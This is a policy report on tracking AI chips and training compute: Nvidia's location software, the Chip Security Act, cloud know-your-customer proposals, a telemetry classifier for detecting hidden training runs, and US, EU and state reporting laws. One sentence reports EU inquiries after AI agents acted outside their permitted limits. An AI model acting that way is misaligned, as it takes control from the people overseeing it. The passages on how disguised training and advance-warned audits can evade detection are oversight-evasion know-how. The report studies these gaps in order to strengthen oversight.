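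The strongest protection, cryptographic confirmation of a chip's identity and configuration, does not work on every chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reported that the software runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but that this confirmation works only on the last two. That would exclude the H100s and H200s in the Texas case, which are Hopper chips.

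At first, customers could decline to install the software, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, considered it unlikely to do much against smuggling. That changed in November 2026. Tom's Hardware, relaying Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia would have to opt in if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (compute providers that specialise in AI) outside the United States. It also promised to continue physical checks at customers' sites after delivery.

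The software covers over 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if all of them were GB300s, they would make up only about 2 percent of the 11 to 17 million H100 equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. The new requirement should raise that share, but Nvidia has not announced a start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has also not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties apply. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

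A more basic problem is that the requirement applies only to companies that present themselves to Nvidia as cloud providers. A reseller that buys from a server maker using a false end-user statement has no reason to install the software. The software would help catch that reseller only if Nvidia or BIS knew which chips should be reporting and investigated those that weren't.

Nvidia can still pressure a customer that refuses inspections. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that his general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times. The refusal gave Nvidia a reason to stop selling to Megaspeed, though it did not show where the chips were.

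Chinese officials object to the software on security grounds. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could give the United States a back door into secure systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. According to Jacobs, the software can only monitor chips and cannot disable them. This should reassure lawful customers, but it also means Nvidia could locate a smuggled chip and be unable to stop it from working.

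### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of verification compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders and Senator Scott had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, so the Act was not law, but Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century.

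The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Companies would also have to report credible information about diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a release from a House committee that supports the bill, described the bill as requiring location verification. But ZDNet Korea, relaying Bloomberg, reported that it does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch. Existing security practices can count toward the requirement, and the commerce secretary can waive some requirements that would harm US competitiveness.

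How much the Act adds will depend on the choice of mechanism. Signal-based checks would produce evidence that does not rely on the owner's word. The bill also allows facility inspections and company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation is a company's own statement that its chips are where they should be, so it would rely on the company's word, as the end-user statement did in the New York case.

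The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, replied in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which makes it harder to argue that verification is infeasible. The decision does not show that the method works against an owner trying to defeat it, because most customers so far have volunteered to use it.

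Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner with enough warning could move or replace hardware before the auditors arrived. Prosecutors in the New York case allege that the group did much the same thing and had time to prepare its replicas before the Commerce Department's inspection.

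## What cloud providers can tell about their customers' computing

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia without identifying the company using it from elsewhere. The compute provider that rents out the chip must at least know who its direct customer is, how many chips that customer rents and for how long, because it has to send a bill.

### What a provider records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on the privacy policies of six compute providers, including Amazon, CoreWeave and Lambda, and on six interviews with providers. The table summarises its findings.

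| Record | Examples | Does the provider normally collect it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, bank details, IP addresses, login times | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
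| Chip measurements | How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the work | Code, training data, model settings | No | Not applicable |

Customers also specify the network when they order, because a large training run needs much faster connections between chips than many small jobs do. The provider therefore knows whether it has supplied one big cluster or several smaller ones.

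The billing data are the hardest to falsify, and they are enough to estimate a customer's compute. Suppose that a customer rents 16,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 23 million chip-hours. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, the estimate is:

Compute = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

23 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider can also calculate an upper limit on the computation without knowing the utilisation. At full speed, these chips could have performed only 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so they could not have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP on their own. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which raises the limit to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the bill does not show which arithmetic the customer used.

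The bill also does not separate a training run from the experiments around it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that a developer's total usage could be two to four times the compute of the actual training run. In the example, the training run might therefore have used between 0.8 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls within that range, so the provider could not tell from the bill whether the customer had crossed it.

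### The know-your-customer proposal

Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for compute, similar to the duties banks have had for decades. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

The government would set a threshold in total FLOP, initially around the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and revise it regularly. The scheme would cover providers with enough chips to exceed the threshold. These providers would make detailed checks only on customers likely to cross it. Egan and Heim expected those customers to be a handful of developers at first.

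For each such customer, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the registered address and a list of directors. It would also identify key staff and beneficial owners, with their nationalities and identity numbers, and check this information against government registers. The customer would have to explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for. If it planned to sublet some of the capacity, the provider would also look into the subtenants. This matters because some of CoreWeave's customers are cloud companies.

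The provider would then keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the customer with 16,000 H100s would trigger the first warning after about 90 days and the second after about 145, assuming 40 percent utilisation. If the provider counted every chip as running at full speed, the first warning would come after 36 days, so the rules would have to specify how to count. A customer that reached the threshold before the provider had finished its checks would lose access.

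Egan and Heim thought these warnings would seldom be needed, because orders of this size usually involve negotiating with a sales team and waiting for scarce chips, so the provider would know about them in advance. The provider would also watch for a change of use, such as a pattern that looked like training from a customer that had said it only wanted to run finished models.

Providers would report to the government only the large customers that matched a "high-risk" profile defined by officials. Signs of high risk could include a name on a sanctions or export-control list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than developers normally use for the most advanced models. A well-known American company training its next model might show none of these signs, so the government would not necessarily learn of the training run.

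A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, with powers to fine providers and order them to stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim wanted early and substantial fines because few banks complied with the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act until the Bank of Boston had to pay $500,000. US regulators had not enforced those rules between 1972 and 1985.

In 2023, Egan and Heim expected the federal register of beneficial owners to make it harder for customers to hide behind shell companies, but the register no longer covers companies formed in the United States. This makes their proposal harder to carry out, because a provider can still ask such a company who owns it but has no federal register in which to check the answer.

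### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues, including Egan, later proposed a broader plan in which compute providers would support the regulation of AI developers, much as airlines and banks support security and financial rules. They gave providers four roles.

As a securer, the cloud provider protects its customers' models from theft and its data centres from attack. As a record keeper, it logs who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace responsibility after an incident. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and compares their statements with their actual use of the hardware. As an enforcer, it slows, limits or cuts off service to customers who break the rules.

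Heim and colleagues judged record keeping and closing a customer's account to be highly feasible with existing technology, because cloud providers already do both. They thought providers could probably identify large training jobs. But a provider cannot check what data went into a model, or block one particular model, without looking at the customer's code or data. Ordinary security measures would fail against a well-funded state hacking group.

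None of the four roles requires a provider to send the government information regularly. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have the provider keep its records and release them only in response to a legal demand or a violation, though they would consider routine reporting for large training runs. Limiting release in this way protects customers better than general reporting, but an authority has to know that something has happened before it can ask for the records.

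### US rules on cloud customers

The United States has tried several times to impose customer checks on cloud companies. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make them verify their foreign customers, to stop hackers from renting American servers anonymously. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers that trained powerful models.

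In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. American providers would have had to identify their foreign customers, make sure foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover domestic customers, a gap that Heim and colleagues wanted the government to close. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the proposal appears to have gone no further. The 2021 order could still be a basis for identity checks, but not for reports on training.

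Congress has approached the issue through export controls. These rules mainly cover goods, software and technology that cross a border, and apply less clearly to a customer who uses a chip over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such use as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024 and a second in January 2026, which then went to the Senate.

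Egan and Heim advised against a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services. They argued that a ban would push customers towards providers elsewhere. They also argued that renting out computing power is easier to control than selling chips, because a provider can switch off a customer's access but cannot recall an exported chip.

In November 2026, BIS narrowed the gap with a worldwide licence rule on remote access by companies based in China. The duty arises from supplying the chips, so suppliers have to ask data centre operators about customers whom the suppliers may never deal with themselves. BIS had already attached customer checks to some licences. Under its January 2026 policy on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, it considers whether a buyer that rents out the chips has procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

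These export rules depend on who the customer is and where its parent company is based. They don't cover an American developer that rents chips in Texas to train a very large model.

### Telling training from other work

A provider would need workload classification to learn what an American developer is doing with rented chips. This means inferring the type of work from measurements, without reading the customer's code or data.

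Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it (inference). To answer a request, a model passes the input through its layers once, which engineers call the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal values should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A standard language model with 100 billion internal values uses roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token (a word or part of a word) for inference and 6 × 10^11 for training.

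Chips also communicate differently when training a model than when serving the public. In a large training run, thousands of chips combine their results after each step and begin the next one together. Heim and colleagues expected such a run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, produce regular patterns of traffic inside the cluster, and exchange little data with the internet. A cluster that serves the public receives requests and sends answers, and its load depends on how many people are using it.

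In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well such differences appear in measurements Nvidia chips already make. Once a second, they recorded nine signals from each chip: how busy its processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, its power draw, its temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out over its connection to the rest of the server. Collecting these signals does not noticeably slow the chip, whereas an earlier method that used more detailed counters added at least 1,200 percent to the running time.

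The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 the researchers had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second samples and used most of them to build a classifier that takes a vote among 400 decision trees. They tested it on samples from runs they had not used to build it.

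The classifier was correct for 98.2 percent of the samples. It recognised 98.9 percent of the training samples and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the others as training. When the researchers built the classifier without data from one GPU model and then tested it on that model, accuracy on undisguised work was above 99 percent for every model left out. A provider might therefore not need to build a new classifier for each generation of chips.

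Even when a provider wrongly flags only 3 percent of non-training jobs, a large share of its alarms can be false. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, 50 of which are training. At these rates it would correctly flag 49 of them, but also 29 of the 950 other jobs, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues worried that an error rate of 5 percent might be too high if each alarm led to a report to a regulator, and 3 percent is not much better.

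A provider could reduce the errors by combining many samples from the same job. This would work well if the errors were random, but not if a certain kind of inference consistently resembled training. The provider could also require more confidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer more alarms and a commercial provider to prefer fewer.

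They also tested the classifier against repeated attempts to disguise training. It still recognised most disguises it had not seen before, but did much worse when the person hiding the training knew how the classifier worked. Further examples improved it. The results suggest that a provider would have to keep updating its classifier and keep the details secret, and should not rely on it alone.

The small scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, on servers with at most eight GPUs, whereas a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. Larger runs may be easier to recognise because they need much more communication between chips, and the classifier did very well on the multi-GPU disguises in the study. Confirming this would require data from a large commercial cluster.

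Power use is also an imperfect way to tell training from inference. Training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, but a provider that measures power does not know how much text the customer has processed. A busy inference cluster can also draw a lot of power for weeks. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder still, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does in inference. Rahman and Tajdari's list of ordinary training runs has no category for reinforcement learning.

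### Training divided among accounts or providers

Each provider sees only its own customers, so a developer could try to stay below a threshold by dividing a training run among several accounts or companies. Banks face a similar problem with customers who break up large cash payments to avoid triggering reports.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) concluded that authorities could probably detect a customer who splits a large training run into smaller jobs to hide its size. Their method adds up the customer's jobs that might belong together and flags the customer for inspection if the total is too high. They based this conclusion on the technical requirements of training and did not test the method on real providers' records.

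Their conclusion depends on several assumptions about the cloud industry:

- Fewer than ten providers can support the training of the most advanced models.
- Those providers verify their customers' identities.
- They record the computation, network traffic and duration of each job.
- They report large jobs, and who ran them, to each other or to a central body.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

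Reporting is the least developed part. Seferis and Fist describe it as only partly in place, and without it each provider would have an accurate record of only one fragment of a customer's computing. Competitors that exchange information about customers may break US antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggested that the authorities publish guidance, as they once did for information about cyber threats, or that Congress pass a law protecting such exchanges. Providers could also use cryptographic methods to find customers they share without revealing the rest of their customer lists.

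The estimated number of providers also looks doubtful by late 2026. Even IREN, a former bitcoin miner, expected to buy about four times as many chips as a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need. Seferis and Fist say the exact number is not important, but the reporting system works only if every additional company joins it.

Detecting divided runs would also extend the checks to many more customers. Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of about 10^24 FLOP or more to catch the parts of a 10^26 FLOP run. A 10^24 FLOP job takes about 700,000 H100 chip-hours, which would cost $1 million to $2 million at the rents assumed earlier. Egan and Heim promised a light burden because they expected to check only a few very large developers. A system that looked for divided runs would have to keep records on universities and medium-sized companies too.

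Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs, and treat an unnecessary inspection as a minor burden. That may be reasonable for a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but less so for a customer with a $1 million job.

### What CoreWeave's contracts allow

Even a provider with good measurements may have promised not to use them in this way. CoreWeave has published redacted versions of its contracts with two of the largest AI developers, Meta and OpenAI. The *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from December 2023, and the *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers "bare metal" computing.

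| CoreWeave's rights | Meta contract | OpenAI contract |
|---|---|---|
| Collect usage statistics | May monitor Meta's use and collect metadata | Only statistics on CoreWeave's own performance, including capacity utilisation |
| Access the customer's files and data | Only to provide the service or as the law requires | Only to meet a legal requirement or binding official demand, after written notice |
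| Examine the data for legal problems | No obligation | No obligation and no right |
| Suspend the service | At its own discretion for emergency maintenance or security, or under an official order | Only in listed cases, such as a court order or a regulator's binding demand |

CoreWeave's contract with Meta allows CoreWeave to collect metadata about Meta's use of the service and use it for any internal business purpose, as long as the metadata does not identify Meta or its confidential information. CoreWeave could probably classify Meta's workloads for its own planning, but this clause would not let it send a regulator the results under Meta's name.

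The OpenAI contract is much stricter. Capacity utilisation is similar to some of the signals Rahman and Tajdari used, so CoreWeave may already have part of the data. However, the statistics must not be enough to reveal OpenAI's confidential information, which probably includes when it trains a model and for how long. If CoreWeave ran a training detector on its own initiative, OpenAI could argue that this broke the contract.

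The bare-metal arrangement may also make the measurements less reliable. Rahman and Tajdari assume that cloud customers do not control the server's operating system. A customer that controls the whole server may also control the software that reads the chip's signals. CoreWeave could still measure power and network traffic outside the server, but with less detail.

Both contracts let CoreWeave disclose confidential information when a court or authority requires it, and in the OpenAI contract CoreWeave also promises to comply with all applicable laws. It must normally try to warn the customer first, if the law permits, so that the customer can challenge the demand. An informal request from an AI authority would not be enough under the OpenAI contract, and even a binding request might not get the information without delay.

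Heim and colleagues suggested that providers could also promote safety through their own terms of service, without waiting for regulation. The two contracts make this look unlikely for the customers that matter most. A developer that pays billions of dollars can negotiate its own terms, and OpenAI obtained tighter limits on monitoring than Meta did. Neither contract expressly lets CoreWeave suspend service because it suspects an unreported training run.

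The identity clauses are less of an obstacle. Both customers guarantee that they have identified themselves accurately and are not on US sanctions lists. But OpenAI may use the computing to serve its own customers, and CoreWeave has no general right to find out who those customers are.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to want such terms. A competitor that knows how long a training run lasts and how many chips it uses can estimate when to expect a new model and roughly how large it will be. Some providers are also competitors. SpaceX, for example, rents computing to Anthropic while training its own Grok models, so it could learn a good deal about Anthropic's plans from detailed measurements.

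Supporters of workload classification reply that it does not involve reading a customer's code, training data or model. Rahman and Tajdari call their signals privacy-preserving for this reason. Heim and colleagues add that data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR mainly protect individuals, while nearly all customers at this scale are companies.

This reply addresses personal privacy better than trade secrets. Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers used chip measurements to tell ten types of model design apart with 95 percent accuracy, and they acknowledge that some metadata could expose details of a customer's data. Measurements that can distinguish training from inference may therefore also reveal something about how a developer builds its models, even if nobody opens the developer's files.

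Providers could limit the damage by applying the checks only above a high threshold, keeping the raw measurements only briefly, and passing on only the conclusion. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" tools will eventually let a customer prove a specific fact about its work, such as the type of data it used, without revealing anything else. Providers already sell services that hide customers' data from the provider, but such proofs need more development.

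Egan and Heim also worried that if only American providers had to make these checks, developers that valued secrecy could rent elsewhere, and the United States would lose both the business and the information. They therefore wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, with an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

### Developers that run their own clusters

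A developer that owns and operates its cluster has no outside provider to check its identity, count its chip-hours or cut off its access. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to such a company, so it could not avoid them by calling its computing internal. Egan and Heim were more tentative and thought the government would probably need new legal authority to cover in-house computing.

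Even with that authority, the company would be keeping records on itself. Its records would be more complete than any cloud provider's, but a regulator would have no second party's bill to check them against. Chip measurements alone would not solve this, because the owner controls all the software on the machines. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would work on such machines only if the hardware prevented the owner from altering the readings, signed them before sending them, and confirmed that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. They leave building such hardware as an open problem.

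## Laws and proposed rules that require reports on training runs and clusters

When a developer trains a model on its own cluster, an authority learns of the run in advance only if the developer has to report it. In 2023 and 2024, the United States came close to requiring such reports, which would have covered hardware as well as training. The laws that have taken effect since then, or will in January 2027, cover only models and their developers.

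### The American attempt to cover training and hardware

In Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers and cluster owners. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

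Until the department set its own thresholds, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, which is the combined 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. The machines also had to be in one data centre and joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The network condition distinguishes a cluster that can work on one large training run from a building of unrelated servers with the same total speed.

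The department's export-control agency, BIS, proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. The rule would therefore have covered a cluster in Malaysia owned by a branch of an American company, but apparently not one owned by a separate Malaysian subsidiary.

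BIS kept the main thresholds but changed the network condition. It raised the minimum speed to 300 gigabits per second. This would still include most modern clusters, since Nvidia's standard H100 design gives each chip a 400-gigabit connection. BIS also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so several linked buildings could count as one cluster.

Under the proposal, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and a chip's peak speed excludes any gain from "sparsity", a technique that doubles the advertised figure by skipping zeros. BIS did not specify the number format, which also affects a cluster's rated speed.

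Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter to list any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned in the next six months. SpaceX's $44 billion chip financing illustrates the timing. SpaceX signed a binding commitment on 24 October 2026 for chips due from January 2027. If it had planned the purchase by 15 October, it would have had to notify BIS by that date, nine days before signing. If it had decided a few days later, the next notice would not have been due until 15 January, and the authorities would have received its securities filing of 26 October first.

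The BIS proposal is less clear about who would have had to report. It covered anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. In the SpaceX deal, an Apollo-managed entity buys the chips and SpaceX operates them, so both might have had to report the same machines. The Apollo entity could have argued that it had bought only racks, which become a cluster when someone connects them. A lender that seized a working cluster after a default would also have come into possession of one.

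After each notice, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Under the proposal, the questions would have had to cover four subjects: training activities and their protection, ownership and security of the finished model, safety test results, and other safety or national security matters. The list does not mention a cluster's location or size, although the executive order expressly required reports of both. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was a minimum.

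BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year answering its questions. BIS would have kept the answers confidential. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, but it did not include routine inspections.

### What remained after January 2025

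President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, and the rule appears to have gone no further. Before the revocation, the government had collected one round of information through a mandatory survey that BIS sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing advanced AI models.

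The Defense Production Act is still in force, and an older executive order lets the Commerce Department collect information under it. So a later administration could probably restart the reports without a new law, but it would have to set new thresholds and justify them as necessary for national defence.

Executive Order 14141, which Biden issued in his last days in office, concerned data centres on federal land. According to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, developers that leased such sites would have had to report the investments or financial capital used to develop and run them. The government could have learned directly from these reports who financed a cluster. Trump revoked that order too, in July 2025.

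On 24 September 2026, U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The bill had not become law by early December.

Five days after the senators introduced the bill, Trump and six technology companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of these commitments involves telling the government about chips, clusters or training runs. An external auditor might see compute records while checking a company's controls, but would work for the company.

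### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider that places such a model on the EU market must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will.

For early warning, what matters most is when the provider learns that the model will cross the threshold. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so providers can know before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold. A run on 16,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days. If the two-week notification period began only then, the Commission might not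 hear of the run until day 32. A provider that has already reserved the chips for 60 days knows the likely total before training starts, so its two weeks should begin before training does.

The count is cumulative. Recital 111 includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission accepts two methods of estimating it. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. The other starts from the model itself:

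Training compute ≈ 6 × number of internal values × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion internal values on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP by this formula, just under the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent, and a true figure 30 percent higher would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The choice of method could therefore decide whether a provider reports a model this close to the threshold.

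The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. Providers also have to keep technical documentation, including the training compute and training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act does not require them to report where the chips are, who owns them or who paid for them. A developer that trains a model outside the EU and never offers it there would probably not have to file a notice.

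The EU's closest equivalent to a hardware reporting rule is in energy law. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s, must report their installed power and energy use every year. These reports would cover every large AI cluster in the EU, but they would not distinguish AI clusters from ordinary data centres or include customers' names.

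### How the Commission has used its powers

The EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

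The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data how they complied with copyright rules.

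The Commission has since concentrated on incidents. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026), citing Heise, reported that the Commission had sent formal requests to several companies after AI agents acted outside their permitted limits. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The subjects reported so far do not include training compute or hardware. The Commission could ask about compute, because it may request any documentation that the Act requires providers to keep. It could also evaluate the model if the answers were inadequate. Etailment reported that the Commission is building secure test environments to avoid relying on providers' statements. Such tests would show what a model can do but would not confirm how many operations went into training it.

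### The three American state laws

Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" in almost the same way, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. None of the three laws requires anyone to report buying or possessing chips.

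California's SB 53 took effect first, on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model. The report includes the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

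Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it does not have to announce the run. A developer with $400 million in revenue could train a model past that threshold, use it only internally, and not report it unless a serious incident occurred.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required cluster owners to identify customers renting enough compute to train the largest models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

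New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main addition is a disclosure statement that a large developer must file before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the statement must give the developer's name and addresses and, if the company is privately held, list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it. The ownership threshold for customers of US banks is 25 percent.

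The state will publish a list of the companies that file. A lender or an export-control agency could use it to see which large companies regard themselves as frontier developers. A new name would suggest that another company was about to train or offer a frontier model. The statement does not cover the owners of the hardware, so a vehicle that bought chips and leased them to a listed developer would not appear.

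New York gave the job to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. The Act does not require the office to compare developers' statements with financial records, but the office may add reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to ask about training runs or clusters, though a developer might argue that hardware records fall outside the Act's purpose.

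Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law requires a similar ownership statement, renewed every year. From 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the largest difference from the other states.

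Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its published framework and the related transparency rules, and may see all material reasonably necessary to check this. An auditor might discover that a known developer had failed to declare a second frontier model, but could not find a developer that had never declared itself, because that developer would not have hired an auditor.

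### The duties compared

| | US proposal of 2024 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Reporter | Developer; buyer or holder of a cluster | Provider of the model | Developer | Developer | Developer |
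| Timing | Quarterly, six months ahead | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will | At release; risk summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | Ownership statement before operating, then every two years; incidents within 72 hours | Ownership statement yearly; incidents within 72 hours |
| Content | Planned runs and clusters, security, safety tests | Evidence that the model meets the condition; training compute on request | Model description, risks, incidents | As in California, plus owners | As in New York, plus audit reports |
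| Recipient | BIS | European Commission | Public and Office of Emergency Services | Public and Department of Financial Services | Public, emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Means of checking | Follow-up questions; inspection powers under the Defense Production Act | Information requests and model evaluations | Penalties and whistleblowers | Penalties | Penalties, whistleblowers and yearly audits from 2028 |
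| Hardware reports | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Status | Never final; order revoked in January 2025 | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best available way to identify which general-purpose models deserve closer attention. It broadly tracks a model's capabilities, developers can calculate it before training begins, and other companies, such as compute providers, have records that could confirm it. Testing for dangerous capabilities would measure risk more directly, but it requires a finished or partly trained model. By then, the company may already be using the model internally, or someone may have stolen it.

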